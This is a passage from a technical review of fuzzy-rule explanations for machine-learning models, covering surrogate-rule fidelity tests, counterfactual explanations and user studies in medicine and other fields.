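so that e₂ counts only for what it adds to e₁. Suppose a fever doubles the odds of flu, and that every patient with a fever has chills and no other patient does. Once the doctor knows about the fever, the chills have a weight of log(1/1) = 0. If the program treated them as separate evidence, it would double the odds again. The drawback is that the result for each symptom depends on the order, since the chills would get all the weight if they came first.

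Estimating these conditional probabilities for many inputs is difficult. Where it isn't feasible, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest assuming that the inputs are independent within each class, which brings back the double counting. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) lets pieces of evidence support or attack each other as well as the hypotheses. A designer can then record that two inputs are related, but someone still has to decide how strongly.

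*Active Learning and Explainable AI for Multi-Objective Optimization of Spin Coated Polymers* (2025) warns that linguistic summaries often include many statements that are true but highly redundant. A reader who sees five such statements may take them for five separate reasons.

### A balance that is not there

Listing the factors for and against a decision side by side can make a clear case look evenly matched. Suppose five inputs each raise a patient's risk by 0.12 and five each lower it by 0.02, so that the risk goes from 0.40 to 0.90. A plain list shows five factors on each side. The fuzzy count avoids this problem because contributions of 0.02 are not "substantial" at all. "Many for" is true to degree 0.75, "few against" is true to degree 1, and only the rule for strong support fires.

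However, ignoring small factors hides their combined effect. The five small contributions add up to −0.10, as much as one fully "substantial" factor, but the count of factors against is 0. Printing the totals (60 points up and 10 points down) solves this problem too, and makes it clear that the sides are unequal.

Equal lists of evidence for and against a conclusion may still not look neutral. If readers treat strong cons the way many of Bonnefon and colleagues' participants did, a doctor will lean against that conclusion. A factor against "high risk" is a factor for "low risk", so the same two lists could lead to different decisions under different headings, though the experiment with stamps did not test that.

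Readers of SHAP contributions can make a more basic mistake by counting twice the factors that lower the risk. The model's estimate of 0.65 already includes these factors, and would be 0.99 without them. A doctor makes this mistake if she reads that exercise and a slow pulse lower the risk and then reduces her own estimate to 0.55 because of them. Evidence against a high risk is a reason to disagree with the model only if the doctor has information that the model lacks, such as that an input is wrong or that the factor matters more than usual in this patient. The explanation can make this clearer by including a note that the estimate of 65% already includes the factors that lower it.

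## Tests of fuzzy explanations against the models they explain

Researchers can measure an explanation's fidelity by computer, without any readers. Most of their tests concern surrogate models made of fuzzy rules.

### From a trained model to a set of rules

The best-known way to learn fuzzy rules from examples is a method that Li-Xin Wang and Jerry Mendel published in 1992. To explain a black box, a program runs it on a set of cases and treats its decisions as the right answers, even where they are wrong. The method then has four steps:

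1. Define a few words for each input, such as "normal" and "high" for blood pressure.
2. Turn each case into a rule by choosing the word that fits each input best and using the black box's decision as the THEN part.
3. Score each rule by multiplying the case's degrees for the chosen words.
4. Where rules have the same IF part but different THEN parts, keep the one with the highest score.

Suppose a black box sorts patients into high and low risk, and the program uses the earlier curves for "high" pressure and "old":

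| Patient | Pressure | Age | "High" | "Old" | Score | Black box's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 144 | 60 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | High risk |
| B | 148 | 60 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 | High risk |
| C | 156 | 65 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | Low risk |

All three patients produce a rule that begins "if the pressure is high and the patient is old". Patient C, whom the black box rates as low risk for some other reason, has the highest score. The program therefore keeps the rule that ends "then the risk is low", although the black box rates the other two patients as high risk.

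Tekin (2026), in *Fuzzy Rule-Based Explanations for Tabular Black-Box Classifiers*, reduces this problem by counting a vote from every case on every rule. High risk gets 0.48 + 0.56 = 1.04 votes and low risk gets 0.81, so the rule's conclusion becomes high risk. The rule's confidence is high risk's share of the votes, 1.04/1.85 = 0.56.

Tekin's program first picks the four to seven inputs that are most informative about the black box's decisions and gives each input three words. It fits a small decision tree to each input separately to find the values at which the black box's decisions tend to change, then centres one word in each interval between those values. It then tries every combination of words (3⁷ = 2,187 for seven inputs) and drops rules that have a confidence below 0.5 or are supported by very few cases. Finally, it deletes conditions from the longer rules as long as this barely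 lowers their confidence. This step reduced the average rule from 5.5 conditions to 3.6, and the average number of rules from 330 to 176.

The rules are written in words, as Mamdani's are, but the program does not clip fuzzy sets or find a centre of gravity. Each rule votes for its class with a weight equal to its firing strength times the square of its confidence, and the program chooses the class with the most votes. The results are therefore better evidence about rules in words than about Mamdani inference as a whole.

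### Fuzzy rules compared with other explanations

Tekin compared these rules with SHAP, LIME, a surrogate made from an ordinary decision tree, and Anchors, which looks for a short rule that almost guarantees the black box's decision for cases similar to the one at hand. The black boxes were random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. The comparison used 13 public datasets from medicine, finance, criminal justice and other fields, ranging from 178 to about 49,000 rows.

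Fidelity was the share of new cases on which the explanation and the black box agreed. Coverage was the share of cases for which a method gave any answer, and stability was how often the answer stayed the same after tiny random changes to the inputs.

| Method | Fidelity | Coverage | Stability | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 0.878 | 0.9996 | 0.986 | 175.8 | 3.61 |
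| Tree surrogate | 0.890 | 1 | 0.994 | 17.3 | 3.96 |
| Anchors | 0.963 | 0.228 | 0.974 | 5.0 | 2.87 |

SHAP and LIME produce feature contributions instead of decisions, so they have no fidelity score, and the comparison cannot show whether fuzzy rules describe a model better than either method. Anchors has the highest fidelity but covers fewer than a quarter of the cases. The strongest alternative to the fuzzy rules is the tree surrogate, which was slightly more faithful, used a tenth as many rules and took a thirteenth of the time to train.

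On the 12 classification datasets, fidelity was 0.889 for the fuzzy rules and 0.900 for the tree. According to a statistical test, the true difference is probably less than five percentage points, the margin Tekin had chosen as unimportant. In a hospital, however, five more disagreements per 100 patients might well be important. Tekin also reports that fuzzy rules with tuned settings scored 0.904 on five datasets, against 0.893 for the tree, but elsewhere describes that tree as untuned. Overall, the results suggest that fuzzy rules imitate a classifier about as well as a tree does.

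The changes to the 1992 method raised its score on the same five datasets from 0.736 to 0.893. Much of this gain comes from one breast cancer dataset, on which the original scored 0.415. Tekin reports a gain of 10.4 points without that dataset, but the gain calculated from the scores for the other four is about 6 points. Using the product instead of the minimum for AND gave the largest single improvement. Choosing the minimum so that a program can identify the limiting condition may therefore reduce fidelity.

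A reader seldom needs the full list of 176 rules, which is too long to read. About 27 rules fire for an average case, and using only the strongest one preserves 99% of the full set's fidelity. Tekin also found that a few rules, typically four per dataset, covered 95% of the cases with a fidelity of 0.873. A doctor could reasonably be shown just one rule, but she would not see any of the rules that fired for the opposite decision.

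### House prices and combined inputs

The rules did much worse at imitating a model that predicts a number. On California Housing, a house-price dataset of about 20,000 records, their fidelity was 0.422, compared with 0.840 for the tree surrogate. Fidelity here is the share of the variation in the black box's predictions that the surrogate reproduces, so a perfect surrogate would score 1 and one that always gave the average prediction would score 0.

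Tekin gives three reasons. The rules can draw on only a few output values, one for each word. Each rule's THEN part is a fixed value rather than a formula, so the output does not follow the inputs within a rule's region. The regions are also coarse because there are few words and inputs.

The second reason cannot explain the gap by itself, because each leaf of an ordinary regression tree also holds a fixed value. But a tree can have a different value in every leaf, and it puts its boundaries where the predictions change. Tekin's program also places boundaries this way when the predictions are classes, but when they are numbers it spaces the words according to the data alone. Better placement and more output values might therefore close some of the gap. Tekin instead proposes Takagi–Sugeno rules, whose formulas a domain expert would find harder to judge. The rules did not fail on every numerical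 target. On a small diabetes dataset they scored 0.741, only three points behind the tree.

A second weakness appears when two inputs matter only in combination. In one artificial test, a case belonged to class 1 if two inputs were both positive or both negative. Neither input alone predicts the class, so a program that examines them separately has no good basis for deciding which values each fuzzy term should cover. The black box classified 98.7% of cases correctly, but the rules' fidelity to it was only 0.736. The tree's fidelity averaged 0.839 but fell to 0.540 in one run.

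Rules in words can describe such a pattern if they combine the right inputs. Aghaeipoor, Sabokrou and Fernández (2023), in *Fuzzy Rule-Based Explainer Systems for Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network on a similar pattern hidden among ten inputs. They calculated each input's contribution to each decision and built rules from only the one, two or three most important inputs. Five rules were enough to describe the network, and the method's fidelity was 93%. The rules also showed how the inputs worked together, which a list of contributions does not show.

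### High fidelity from two rules

Aghaeipoor and colleagues tested their method on six datasets and compared it with ECLAIRE, which extracts rules with exact thresholds from deep networks. They found no significant difference in fidelity, but a test on only six datasets could easily miss a real difference. Most of the fuzzy rule sets were much smaller than ECLAIRE's. For a breast cancer dataset with 1,000 gene measurements, about 30 rules with two conditions each were enough, and together they used only about ten of the measurements.

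Another breast cancer dataset exposed a flaw in fidelity as a measure. Most of the patients belonged to one class, and the two versions of the method that scored highest on fidelity produced only two or three rules, too few to describe all the classes. Aghaeipoor and colleagues concluded that these scores were unreliable.

If a black box rates 95 of 100 patients as low risk, the single rule "the risk is low" has a fidelity of 95%. It fails for all five high-risk patients, whose ratings the doctor most needs explained. Reporting fidelity separately for each class would reveal this.

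### What the score leaves out

A more basic limit is that fidelity does not measure what the words mean to a reader. If a programmer swapped the labels "low" and "high" throughout Tekin's rules, every fidelity score would stay the same, but readers would draw the opposite conclusions. Agreement between a surrogate and its model therefore cannot show that readers understand either the surrogate or the model.

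Tekin accepts that only a study with users could establish this, and offers indirect evidence instead. By one count, a fuzzy rule has 3.6 pieces of information to remember and a tree's rule has 8.6. But that count treats a threshold such as "age below 42.5" as two pieces and a phrase such as "age is low" as one. Fuzzy rules and tree rules have nearly the same number of conditions, 3.61 and 3.96. The better argument for fuzzy wording is that the trees used rescaled inputs, so a typical condition was "thal ≤ −0.16", which means nothing to a doctor. But a programmer could fix that by converting the thresholds back to ordinary units.

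In one of Tekin's examples, a model predicts that a 22-year-old defendant will reoffend. Three rules fire. The first cites the defendant's youth and many previous offences, the second cites juvenile offences and a minor current charge, and the third cites the many previous offences. The explanation presents their agreement as a sign that the model is consistent. But the first and third rules both rely on the number of previous offences, so they would agree even if the model had little other evidence. The same double counting occurs when a patient's list includes two related cholesterol values.

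Disagreement among the rules is potentially more useful, since it resembles a list of evidence for and against. Tekin measures it with entropy. If p is the share of the total firing strength that supports a class, the entropy is

H = −(sum over the classes of p × log₂ p).

If the rules for high risk fire with a total strength of 0.9 and those for low risk with 0.3, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25 and the entropy is 0.81. With two classes, the entropy is 0 when all the rules that fire support the same class and 1 when the total strength is split evenly between the classes. Across 12 datasets, the entropy had an average rank correlation of 0.42 with the black box's uncertainty.

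However, entropy was poor at identifying the cases that the black box got wrong. It scored 0.586 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the black box's own probabilities scored 0.766. A program should therefore use the probabilities to tell a doctor how uncertain a decision is, and the conflicting rules to show her what the uncertainty is about.

Sentences that only count contributions would also do badly on a fidelity test, because a count ignores their total strength. If six of ten factors each add 0.06 to a patient's risk and three each subtract 0.15, "many factors raise the risk and a few lower it" is true, but the risk is below the baseline. Someone guessing the model's prediction from that sentence would get this patient wrong.

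### What would have changed the decision

Counterfactual explanations describe how a case would have to differ for the model to give a different answer. They suit a doctor who has an alternative in mind, because they show her what separates that alternative from the model's answer.

In *Generation and Evaluation of Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Decision Trees*, Stepin, Alonso and colleagues wrote a program that explains why a classifier chose one class and what would have led it to choose another. They tested the program with three ordinary decision trees and two fuzzy classifiers with Mamdani-style inference, using the colour, bitterness and strength of 400 beers of eight styles. The program explained that one beer was a Belgian strong ale because its colour was black and its strength high, and that it would have been a stout if its strength were standard.

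That explanation came from an ordinary tree, and it gets the colour wrong. The beer's colour value was 28, within the range the expert had defined as "brown" (19 to 29). The tree had only checked that the value was at least 25, so the program chose the word that best matched the whole range from 25 upwards, which was "black". The fuzzy classifier's rule for the same beer correctly gave "brown", because it used the expert's words from the start. An explanation can therefore reflect a model's condition fairly well and still misdescribe the case it is meant to explain.

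Stepin and colleagues counted the conditions in each explanation and measured how far the nearest alternative was from the actual case, but they did not measure fidelity. The main sentence had about two conditions with every classifier. They concluded that the fuzzy classifiers generally found closer alternatives than the ordinary trees. But the distance is the number of conditions that differ divided by the number available, so a larger set of conditions makes it smaller. The main fuzzy classifier's average distance was 0.077, or 1/13, and its three inputs have 13 words between them. The smallest tree's was 0.143, or 1/7, and its eight leaves mean it has seven splits. In both cases the nearest alternative was one condition away, so these distances are no reason to prefer fuzzy rules.

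A medical test gives stronger evidence. *Fuzzy-LORE* (Maaroof, Moreno and colleagues, 2022) explains a model that a hospital in Reus, Spain, used to estimate diabetic patients' risk of retinopathy, a disease of the retina. The model combines hundreds of fuzzy decision trees, uses nine inputs and is correct about 80% of the time. For each patient, the program generates similar hypothetical patients, runs the model on them and fits one small fuzzy tree to the results. The tree makes its decisions with a form of Mamdani inference that takes the minimum for AND, multiplies the result by the rule's degree of support and keeps the largest value for each class.

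The small trees agreed with the model on all 1,111 test patients and on 99% of the invented neighbours. These scores are higher than Tekin's partly because the task is easier. Each tree has to imitate the model only around a single patient, and the model is built from the same fuzzy words. An earlier version with ordinary trees did equally well on both measures. The fuzzy trees were clearly better only on the counterfactual cases, where they agreed with the model 96% of the time, compared with 89% for the ordinary trees.

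One patient, aged 61, had an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) of 9. The program's rule for the high-risk decision was that HbA1c was "More9", a label that fitted the reading to degree 0.8. A doctor would probably take the label to mean "more than 9", which is false for a reading of exactly 9. The counterfactual patient was the same except for an HbA1c of 6.5. The program chose 6.5 because it is in the middle of the range for "6 to 7". It did not check whether a smaller drop would have been enough, so 6.5 is not necessarily the level that the patient has to reach.

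Zhang, Wagner and Garibaldi, in *Counterfactual rule generation for fuzzy rule-based classification systems*, tried to avoid recommending irrelevant changes. They used a statistical method to find the inputs most directly linked to the decision, then learned Mamdani rules from those inputs with the Wang–Mendel method. To explain a decision, the program finds the most similar rule with a different conclusion and moves each input to the value that fits that rule best.

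Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 100 irises of two species. Leaving out one of the four inputs reduced the average size of the changes needed to alter a flower's classification (the sum of their squares) from 0.739 to 0.644, and every change produced the desired classification with or without that input. For one flower, the sepal length had to fall by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the petal length and width had to rise by 0.77 and 0.66. Longer petals would not turn one species into another, although Zhang and colleagues describe the links as at least approximately causal. The explanation describes what would change the classifier's answer, so it is useful for checking the classifier but not for advising anyone what to do.

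### Changes too small for words

A counterfactual in words can also leave out the change that altered the model's output. Suppose a model switches from high to low risk when a patient's blood pressure falls from 165 to 161. Both readings are fully "high" on the earlier curve, so they would be described identically and the switch would seem to have no cause.

Bensalem, Djelil and colleagues (2026), in *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge*, measured how often fuzzy descriptions hide changes to a model's inputs. They trained a model to predict whether American flights would arrive more than 15 minutes late, and used a standard program called DiCE to produce about 19,000 counterfactual flights. They then described each original flight and its counterfactual in a fixed vocabulary of fuzzy words and compared the two descriptions. Every altered input got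 a new description in only 30.8% of the counterfactuals. In nearly all the others, the description hid at least one of the changes that had produced the new prediction.

Their own version of the program measures the size of a change by how far it moves a value along the sequence of words. When the only words are "normal" and "high", a pressure of 144 is at position 0.6, and every pressure above 160 is at position 1. All of this program's counterfactuals passed the test, as its design guarantees. Giving the model positions instead of the original numbers lowered its accuracy only slightly, from 87.8% to 87.5%.

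The test is still a weak guide to what a reader would notice. A one-point change in pressure passes, because 160 is "high" in this scheme and 159 is "mostly high to normal". The vocabulary also came from common sense, not from the people who would read the explanations. Bensalem and colleagues have begun trials with users in education.

For the same model, the two programs also tended to change different inputs, with an average overlap of 38% (the number of inputs changed by both divided by the number changed by either). Both can be correct, since a decision usually has several alternatives. The choice of vocabulary therefore affects which reasons a reader sees, as well as their wording.

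### Making the model itself readable

A developer can avoid the question of fidelity by using a readable model to make the decisions. In *FAME*, Gökmen, Güven and Kumbasar (2025) built such a model from small fuzzy systems whose outputs add up to the prediction. Each system has one input and five rules, so the number of rules doesn't grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Each system's output is its exact contribution to the prediction, so nobody has to estimate that contribution with a method such as SHAP. The THEN parts of the rules are linear formulas, which makes them Takagi–Sugeno rules rather than Mamdani rules.

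One version of the model let any number of the words for an input apply at once, while the more readable version allowed at most two. This restriction usually made the model somewhat less accurate. On a concrete-strength dataset, for example, the typical error rose from 0.34 to 0.39, on a scale where always guessing the average gives about 1. With a different training setting, however, the readable version had a slightly lower error on the same data, 0.367 against 0.370.

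An optional first step, which replaces the original inputs with a few weighted mixtures of them, harms readability more. On five of the six datasets, the readable version did about as well without this step. On the sixth, which concerns the severity of Parkinson's disease, the step reduced the error from 0.81 to 0.45. But it produces rules with conditions such as "if 0.4 times the first measurement minus 0.2 times the second is low", and a doctor has no experience of what is low for such a quantity. The developer therefore has to choose between accurate predictions and rules that an expert can check on the Parkinson's data.

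### Rules combined with language models

Two systems from 2026 combine fuzzy rules with language models but divide the work differently. *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (2026) uses fuzzy rules to explain a controller whose workings are hidden, whereas Assilian used them to control the steam engine. A fuzzy program calculates how important each input is and produces IF-THEN rules. One language-model agent works out what kind of explanation the user wants and selects the tools, and another turns the numbers and rules into a report. Two optional agents answer follow-up questions and check that the system ran properly.

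*Multi-Modal Generative Fuzzy System* (2026) describes a system that answers questions in several stages and uses a language model for part of the fuzzy reasoning. Each rule covers a subject area, and the language model rates how well a question fits that area, using a phrase instead of a number. The THEN part of the rule is a component that answers the question, which makes the rule closer to Takagi and Sugeno's form than to Mamdani's. The program puts the phrase in front of the answer and passes both to the next stage.

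The first arrangement is easier to check because its rules and numbers exist before the language model writes anything, so an engineer can compare them with the controller. When a language model supplies the membership degrees, an expert has no curve to inspect and cannot correct a word's meaning by moving a cut-off.

Even in the first arrangement, the rules may misrepresent the controller, and the text may misrepresent the rules. If the rules match the controller in 90% of cases, the text matches the rules in 90%, and the errors are independent, both match in only 81%. A developer can test the text without human readers by having a program extract the inputs and directions that each report mentions and compare them with the rules.

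## What experts and other users made of the explanations

Researchers have measured whether readers like an explanation, whether they understand it, and whether they make better decisions with it. These results can differ for the same explanation. In one hospital study, physicians found a rule easy to understand but still asked the designers to remove it.

### Physicians who wanted the rules removed

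Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026), in *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, designed an interface for a planned system that would recommend ventilator settings for intensive-care patients. They showed mock-ups to four physicians and later to four nurses at a German university hospital. The main screen displayed the recommendation, how certain the system was, and a warning if any input value was unusual. A second screen listed the available inputs, ranked the most important ones in a bar chart, and gave an if-then rule that approximated how the system reached its recommendation.

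The physicians correctly explained what the rule meant. Three agreed that it was easy to understand and well presented, and the fourth gave no answer. But all four rated it unsuitable for everyday clinical work. They feared that it would make the model look simpler than it was, and that inexperienced colleagues would learn wrong or unvalidated rules from it. Three wrote that it could create a false sense of security. Because the objections were so strong, Jung and colleagues did not show the rule to the nurses.

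Jung and colleagues describe the rules as simplified and shown as text or as a decision tree. They do not mention fuzzy sets or degrees of membership, and nothing else in the study suggests that the rules were fuzzy. The physicians were therefore objecting to a short rule that stands in for a complicated model, as a fuzzy surrogate also does, rather than to words such as "high" in place of exact thresholds. Fuzzy rules that make the decision themselves cannot misrepresent another model in this way, but a novice could still learn an unvalidated rule from them.

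The four physicians came from one research group and had all taken part in earlier stages of the project. They rated the rule after discussing it together, so their answers were not independent, and they saw invented data instead of a working model. Their reasons are still worth taking seriously, partly because future users of the system had earlier picked this kind of rule from 17 types of explanation in a questionnaire. This kind of rule seems to have lost its appeal once physicians discussed what their colleagues would do with it.

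The physicians and nurses also disagreed about the bar chart. Both groups read it correctly, for example by naming the input with an importance of 80%. Most of the physicians thought it suited clinical work, though one asked what consequences he should draw from it. The nurses tended to rate it unsuitable and wanted less information on the screen. They would probably also object to a full list of factors for and against a recommendation.

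### Spotting a fuzzy classifier's mistakes

Fernández, Gámez and colleagues tested fuzzy explanations in *A User Study on the Utility of Context-aware Explanations*. In 2024 they recruited 26 researchers through the mailing lists of fuzzy-logic societies and asked them to check how a fuzzy decision tree had classified beers by colour, bitterness and strength. The participants were experts in the method, but they were not selected for knowing about beer and so could not be assumed to be domain experts.

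Each participant rated four classifications, two right and two wrong, as correct, incorrect or doubtful. They could see the tree and the beer's degrees of membership at each branch. Half of them read a plain explanation, for example that a beer was a stout because of its brown or black colour and its "session" (low) or standard strength. As simple evidence for and against the classification, the other half also read which of these features were usual for the style and which were not, for example that a stout does not usually have a session strength.

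With 13 people in each group and two beers of each kind, the percentages that Fernández and colleagues report correspond to these counts:

| | Plain explanation | With usual and unusual features |
|---|---|---|
| Right classifications judged correct | 20 of 26 | 20 of 26 |
| Wrong classifications judged correct | 16 of 26 | 16 of 26 |
| Wrong classifications judged doubtful | 8 of 26 | 5 of 26 |
| Wrong classifications judged incorrect | 2 of 26 | 5 of 26 |
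| Average time per beer | 51 seconds | 76 seconds |

Fernández and colleagues conclude that the longer explanations helped people detect errors. The improvement was three judgements out of 26, which could easily be chance, and they report no significance test. Both groups accepted the same number of wrong classifications. At most, the extra sentence turned some doubts into firm rejections, which took people about 50% longer to reach. Even so, 17 of the 26 participants agreed that the information was useful for the task.

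People who understood membership degrees and could follow the whole calculation still accepted most of the wrong answers, probably because the tree had applied its rules correctly. A reader has to know something about beer to see that the rules did not suit a particular one. Brewers might have done better with the same explanations, but the study included none.

### Ratings of words and numbers

Stepin, Alonso-Moral and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study on how humans appreciate automated counterfactual explanations*, used the same beers but asked only for opinions. Their classifier was a set of fuzzy rules with Mamdani-style inference. For each beer, readers saw what would have made the classifier choose a different style, in three versions. One strong ale would have been a stout:

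- if its colour were black (the short version);
- if its bitterness were low or low-medium, its colour black, and its strength standard, high or very high (the long version);
- if its colour were darker (30.501) and its strength smaller (0.078) (the version with numbers).

In the first survey, 18 people rated all three versions for five beers on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Version | Informative | Trustworthy | Accurate | Relevant | Readable |
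|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4.64 | 4.63 | 4.56 | 4.76 | 5.70 |
| Long | 5.09 | 4.50 | 4.51 | 4.21 | 4.21 |
| With numbers | 4.94 | 4.87 | 5.02 | 5.10 | 5.67 |

In the second survey, 60 other people each rated one version from 1 to 5. Average satisfaction was 3.10 for the short version, 2.86 for the long one and 3.22 for the one with numbers. Trust was almost the same for the short version (3.38) and the one with numbers (3.35).

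The ratings mildly support printing a number beside a word, since the explanation with numbers seemed more accurate to readers and no harder to read. But the versions also proposed different changes to the beer, so readers may have preferred the changes rather than the numbers. Many of the readers were also specialists. In the first survey, 12 of the 18 listed explainable AI as a field of expertise and nine listed fuzzy logic.

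These surveys cannot show whether any version improves decisions. To avoid showing misleading explanations, Stepin and colleagues left out every beer the classifier got wrong, so readers had no mistakes to find. "Accurate" in the table means an explanation seemed accurate to readers. Nobody asked readers to predict what the classifier would do with another beer, which would have tested their understanding.

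### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller proposed software that gives evidence for and against each option but recommends none. Experiments based on this proposal measured the decisions of members of the public recruited online.

Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether 12 American houses had a low, medium or high price, based on six features such as age and location. They chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half. One group saw the model's prediction and the weight of evidence for and against it. A second group saw the same evidence but not the prediction. The third saw the evidence for and against all three price levels, again without the prediction.

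Participants assigned a probability to each price, and Le and colleagues scored these probabilities with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A probability of 80% scores 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence for every price |
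|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

People who saw evidence for every price made slightly but significantly better judgements than either other group, in about the same time. They were much less likely to follow the model's mistakes (over-reliance) but somewhat more likely to reject its correct answers (under-reliance).

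Hiding the prediction alone did not improve judgements (middle column). People in that group did not know which price the evidence was about, and many ignored it. In an earlier experiment by Gajos and Mamykina, people did make better decisions when they saw an explanation without a recommendation. Le and colleagues suggest that the explanations in that experiment were easier to connect to an answer.

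This is good evidence for showing people the alternatives, but it does not show that presenting factors on both sides is better than presenting only one side, because all three groups saw both. A direct test would give everyone the same recommendation and hide the opposing factors from half of them.

Le and colleagues also asked 95 other people to explain their choices in writing. For 10 of the 12 houses, those who saw evidence for every price mentioned evidence more often than the other groups did. Some of them weighed it much as Franklin's moral algebra recommends. One participant dismissed the negative evidence from the kitchen and the fireplaces because they thought the construction, age and location mattered more. Others noticed that the evidence for a low price was about as strong as the evidence for a medium price, and so recognised that the model's prediction was uncertain.

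However, every participant chose a medium price for one house whose price was high. All the evidence about a medium price supported it, and there was strong evidence against a high price. Listing the evidence for and against did not prevent the error, because the same mistaken model had produced both lists.

### Two experiments that found no gain in accuracy

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested something closer to an explanation built from SHAP contributions. Participants read 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the probability that the person's income was above the median. Kornowicz sorted the SHAP contributions of a simple model into factors for and against a high income, and showed the two groups side by side, both in a bar chart and in text. The text was needed because people in a pretest had not understood the bar charts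 well.

Kornowicz divided the participants into five groups. One had no help, one saw only the model's estimate, one saw only the evidence, and one saw both. The fifth group, which represented Miller's proposal, had separate buttons for the evidence in favour and the evidence against. Participants received £3 and could earn up to £6 more for accurate estimates. Miller's approach did not significantly improve their decisions, and they made little use of the evidence. Kornowicz registered the hypotheses before collecting data, so this result is less likely to reflect selective analysis.

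Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, also found no overall difference in accuracy. They gave 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. The advice came from the language model GPT-4 and was right 70% of the time. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation averaged 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

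The recommendations did change the kind of errors people made. Benk and Miller measured this with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two kinds of case apart from how much evidence they need before they say yes. Let H be the share of real themes that a person accepts and F the share of false ones. Let Z turn a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that Z(0.5) = 0 and smaller shares have negative values. Then

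sensitivity d′ = Z(H) − Z(F), and threshold c = −(Z(H) + Z(F))/2.

A threshold of 0 is neutral, and a positive threshold means a person says yes only on strong evidence. People without help had a baseline threshold of 1.16. A recommendation lowered it by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Without a recommendation, the evidence tools did not change the threshold significantly.

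Suppose someone with a sensitivity of 1.6 uses a threshold of 1.16. This person accepts 36% of the real themes and 2.5% of the false ones. If the threshold drops by 0.34, they accept 49% of the real themes and 5.3% of the false ones. In the forensic setting that Benk and Miller have in mind, that would mean about twice as many false accusations.

Benk and Miller regard this shift as a hidden bias, but their participants were very cautious to begin with, and the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Whether that is harmful depends on which error is worse. In screening for a dangerous disease, a lower threshold might be an improvement. Adding an explanation to a recommendation lowered the threshold further, which is more worrying because a doctor is supposed to use the explanation to question the recommendation.

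They also report that people with more knowledge of the task were just as susceptible to the shift. This is weak evidence about doctors or engineers, because all the participants were lay people and the knowledge was about word puzzles.

### Medical systems built on fuzzy rules

Developers of medical systems often give readability as a reason for using fuzzy rules. Checcucci, Rosati and colleagues (2023), in *Machine-Learning-Based Tool to Predict Target Prostate Biopsy Outcomes*, describe a tool that predicts whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer, so that some patients can avoid the procedure. The tool uses six inputs, including the result of a physical examination, a score from an MRI scan and a measure based on a blood test. A program derived the tool's 29 fuzzy rules from the records of 1,448 earlier patients. The tool can list the rules that match each new patient.

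Checcucci and colleagues write that even users without a technical background can easily understand why the tool assigned a patient to a class, because people use rules in daily life. They did not test this with users. The claim is plausible for a list of 29 rules about six familiar quantities, which is far shorter than most rule sets that programs extract from black boxes. They add that logistic regression, a standard statistical method, gives only a prediction and no help interpreting it, but its coefficients directly show how much each input contributes.

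The rules also matched only 64% of the original patients. A support vector machine classified the other 36%, and because it gives no rules, a urologist would have had none to read for those patients.

A urologist would need to question the tool's advice, which was right for 69% of 181 new patients, compared with 67% for logistic regression. Checcucci and colleagues report that it would have avoided 28 of the biopsies (15%), but 11 of those 28 patients had cancer, six of them of the lowest grade. According to the detailed results, the tool detected 92.1% of cancers among the original patients (its sensitivity) and recognised 38.2% of the healthy patients (its specificity). The abstract mistakenly gives 92.1% as the specificity.

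Doctors had more influence on the wording in the system that El-Sappagh, Alonso and colleagues described in *A multilayer multimodal detection and prediction model based on explainable artificial intelligence* (2021). A random forest, which combines many decision trees, first classifies a patient as healthy, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's disease. It was right about 94% of the time in tests on data from a large American and Canadian study. Twenty-two simpler classifiers then provide explanations, with one decision tree and one set of fuzzy rules for each of 11 kinds of data, such as brain scans, memory tests and medical history. El-Sappagh and colleagues agreed the words for the explanations with a physician, which reduces the risk that readers interpret a word like "high" differently from how it is defined in the program.

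The researchers report that the physicians who worked with them especially appreciated explanations based on several kinds of data. This is the opinion of collaborators, and the researchers did not measure whether other physicians understood the explanations or made better diagnoses with them.

The design also hides evidence against the diagnosis, because the system shows an explanation only if the simple classifier behind it agrees with the random forest. For a typical patient, 13 of the 22 simple classifiers agreed, but for one patient only three did. A physician would see those three explanations and none from the other 19. The system helpfully reports how accurate each simple classifier is, since some are very weak. The fuzzy rules based on vital signs were right 45% of the time, whereas always answering "mildly impaired" would be right for 46% of the people in the study.

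Some of the explanations refer to data that the random forest never used. Its first stage ignores brain scans, but two of the simple classifiers rely entirely on MRI. El-Sappagh and colleagues say they did not aim to explain how the forest works, and they compare their approach to asking several doctors, who may justify the same diagnosis in different ways. But a physician who discovers that an MRI measurement was wrong may distrust a diagnosis that did not depend on it.

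Readers may also mistake a score from a formula for a test of comprehension. *Transfer learning with fuzzy decision support for multi-class lung disease classification* (Yadav, Singh and colleagues, 2025) adds 24 fuzzy rules to neural networks that classify chest X-rays, and gives its best system a "comprehensibility index" of 0.823. The formula adds weighted counts of simple rules and readable terms and divides by the number of rules, so no reader is involved. One of the rules begins "if F1 is high and F2 is medium", where F1 and F2 are features the network computes. Both conditions are short and use ordinary words, but a radiologist could not check them without knowing what the features represent. The paper's other figures also need caution, because it describes its data both as 5,000 images in four classes and as 8,409 images in six.

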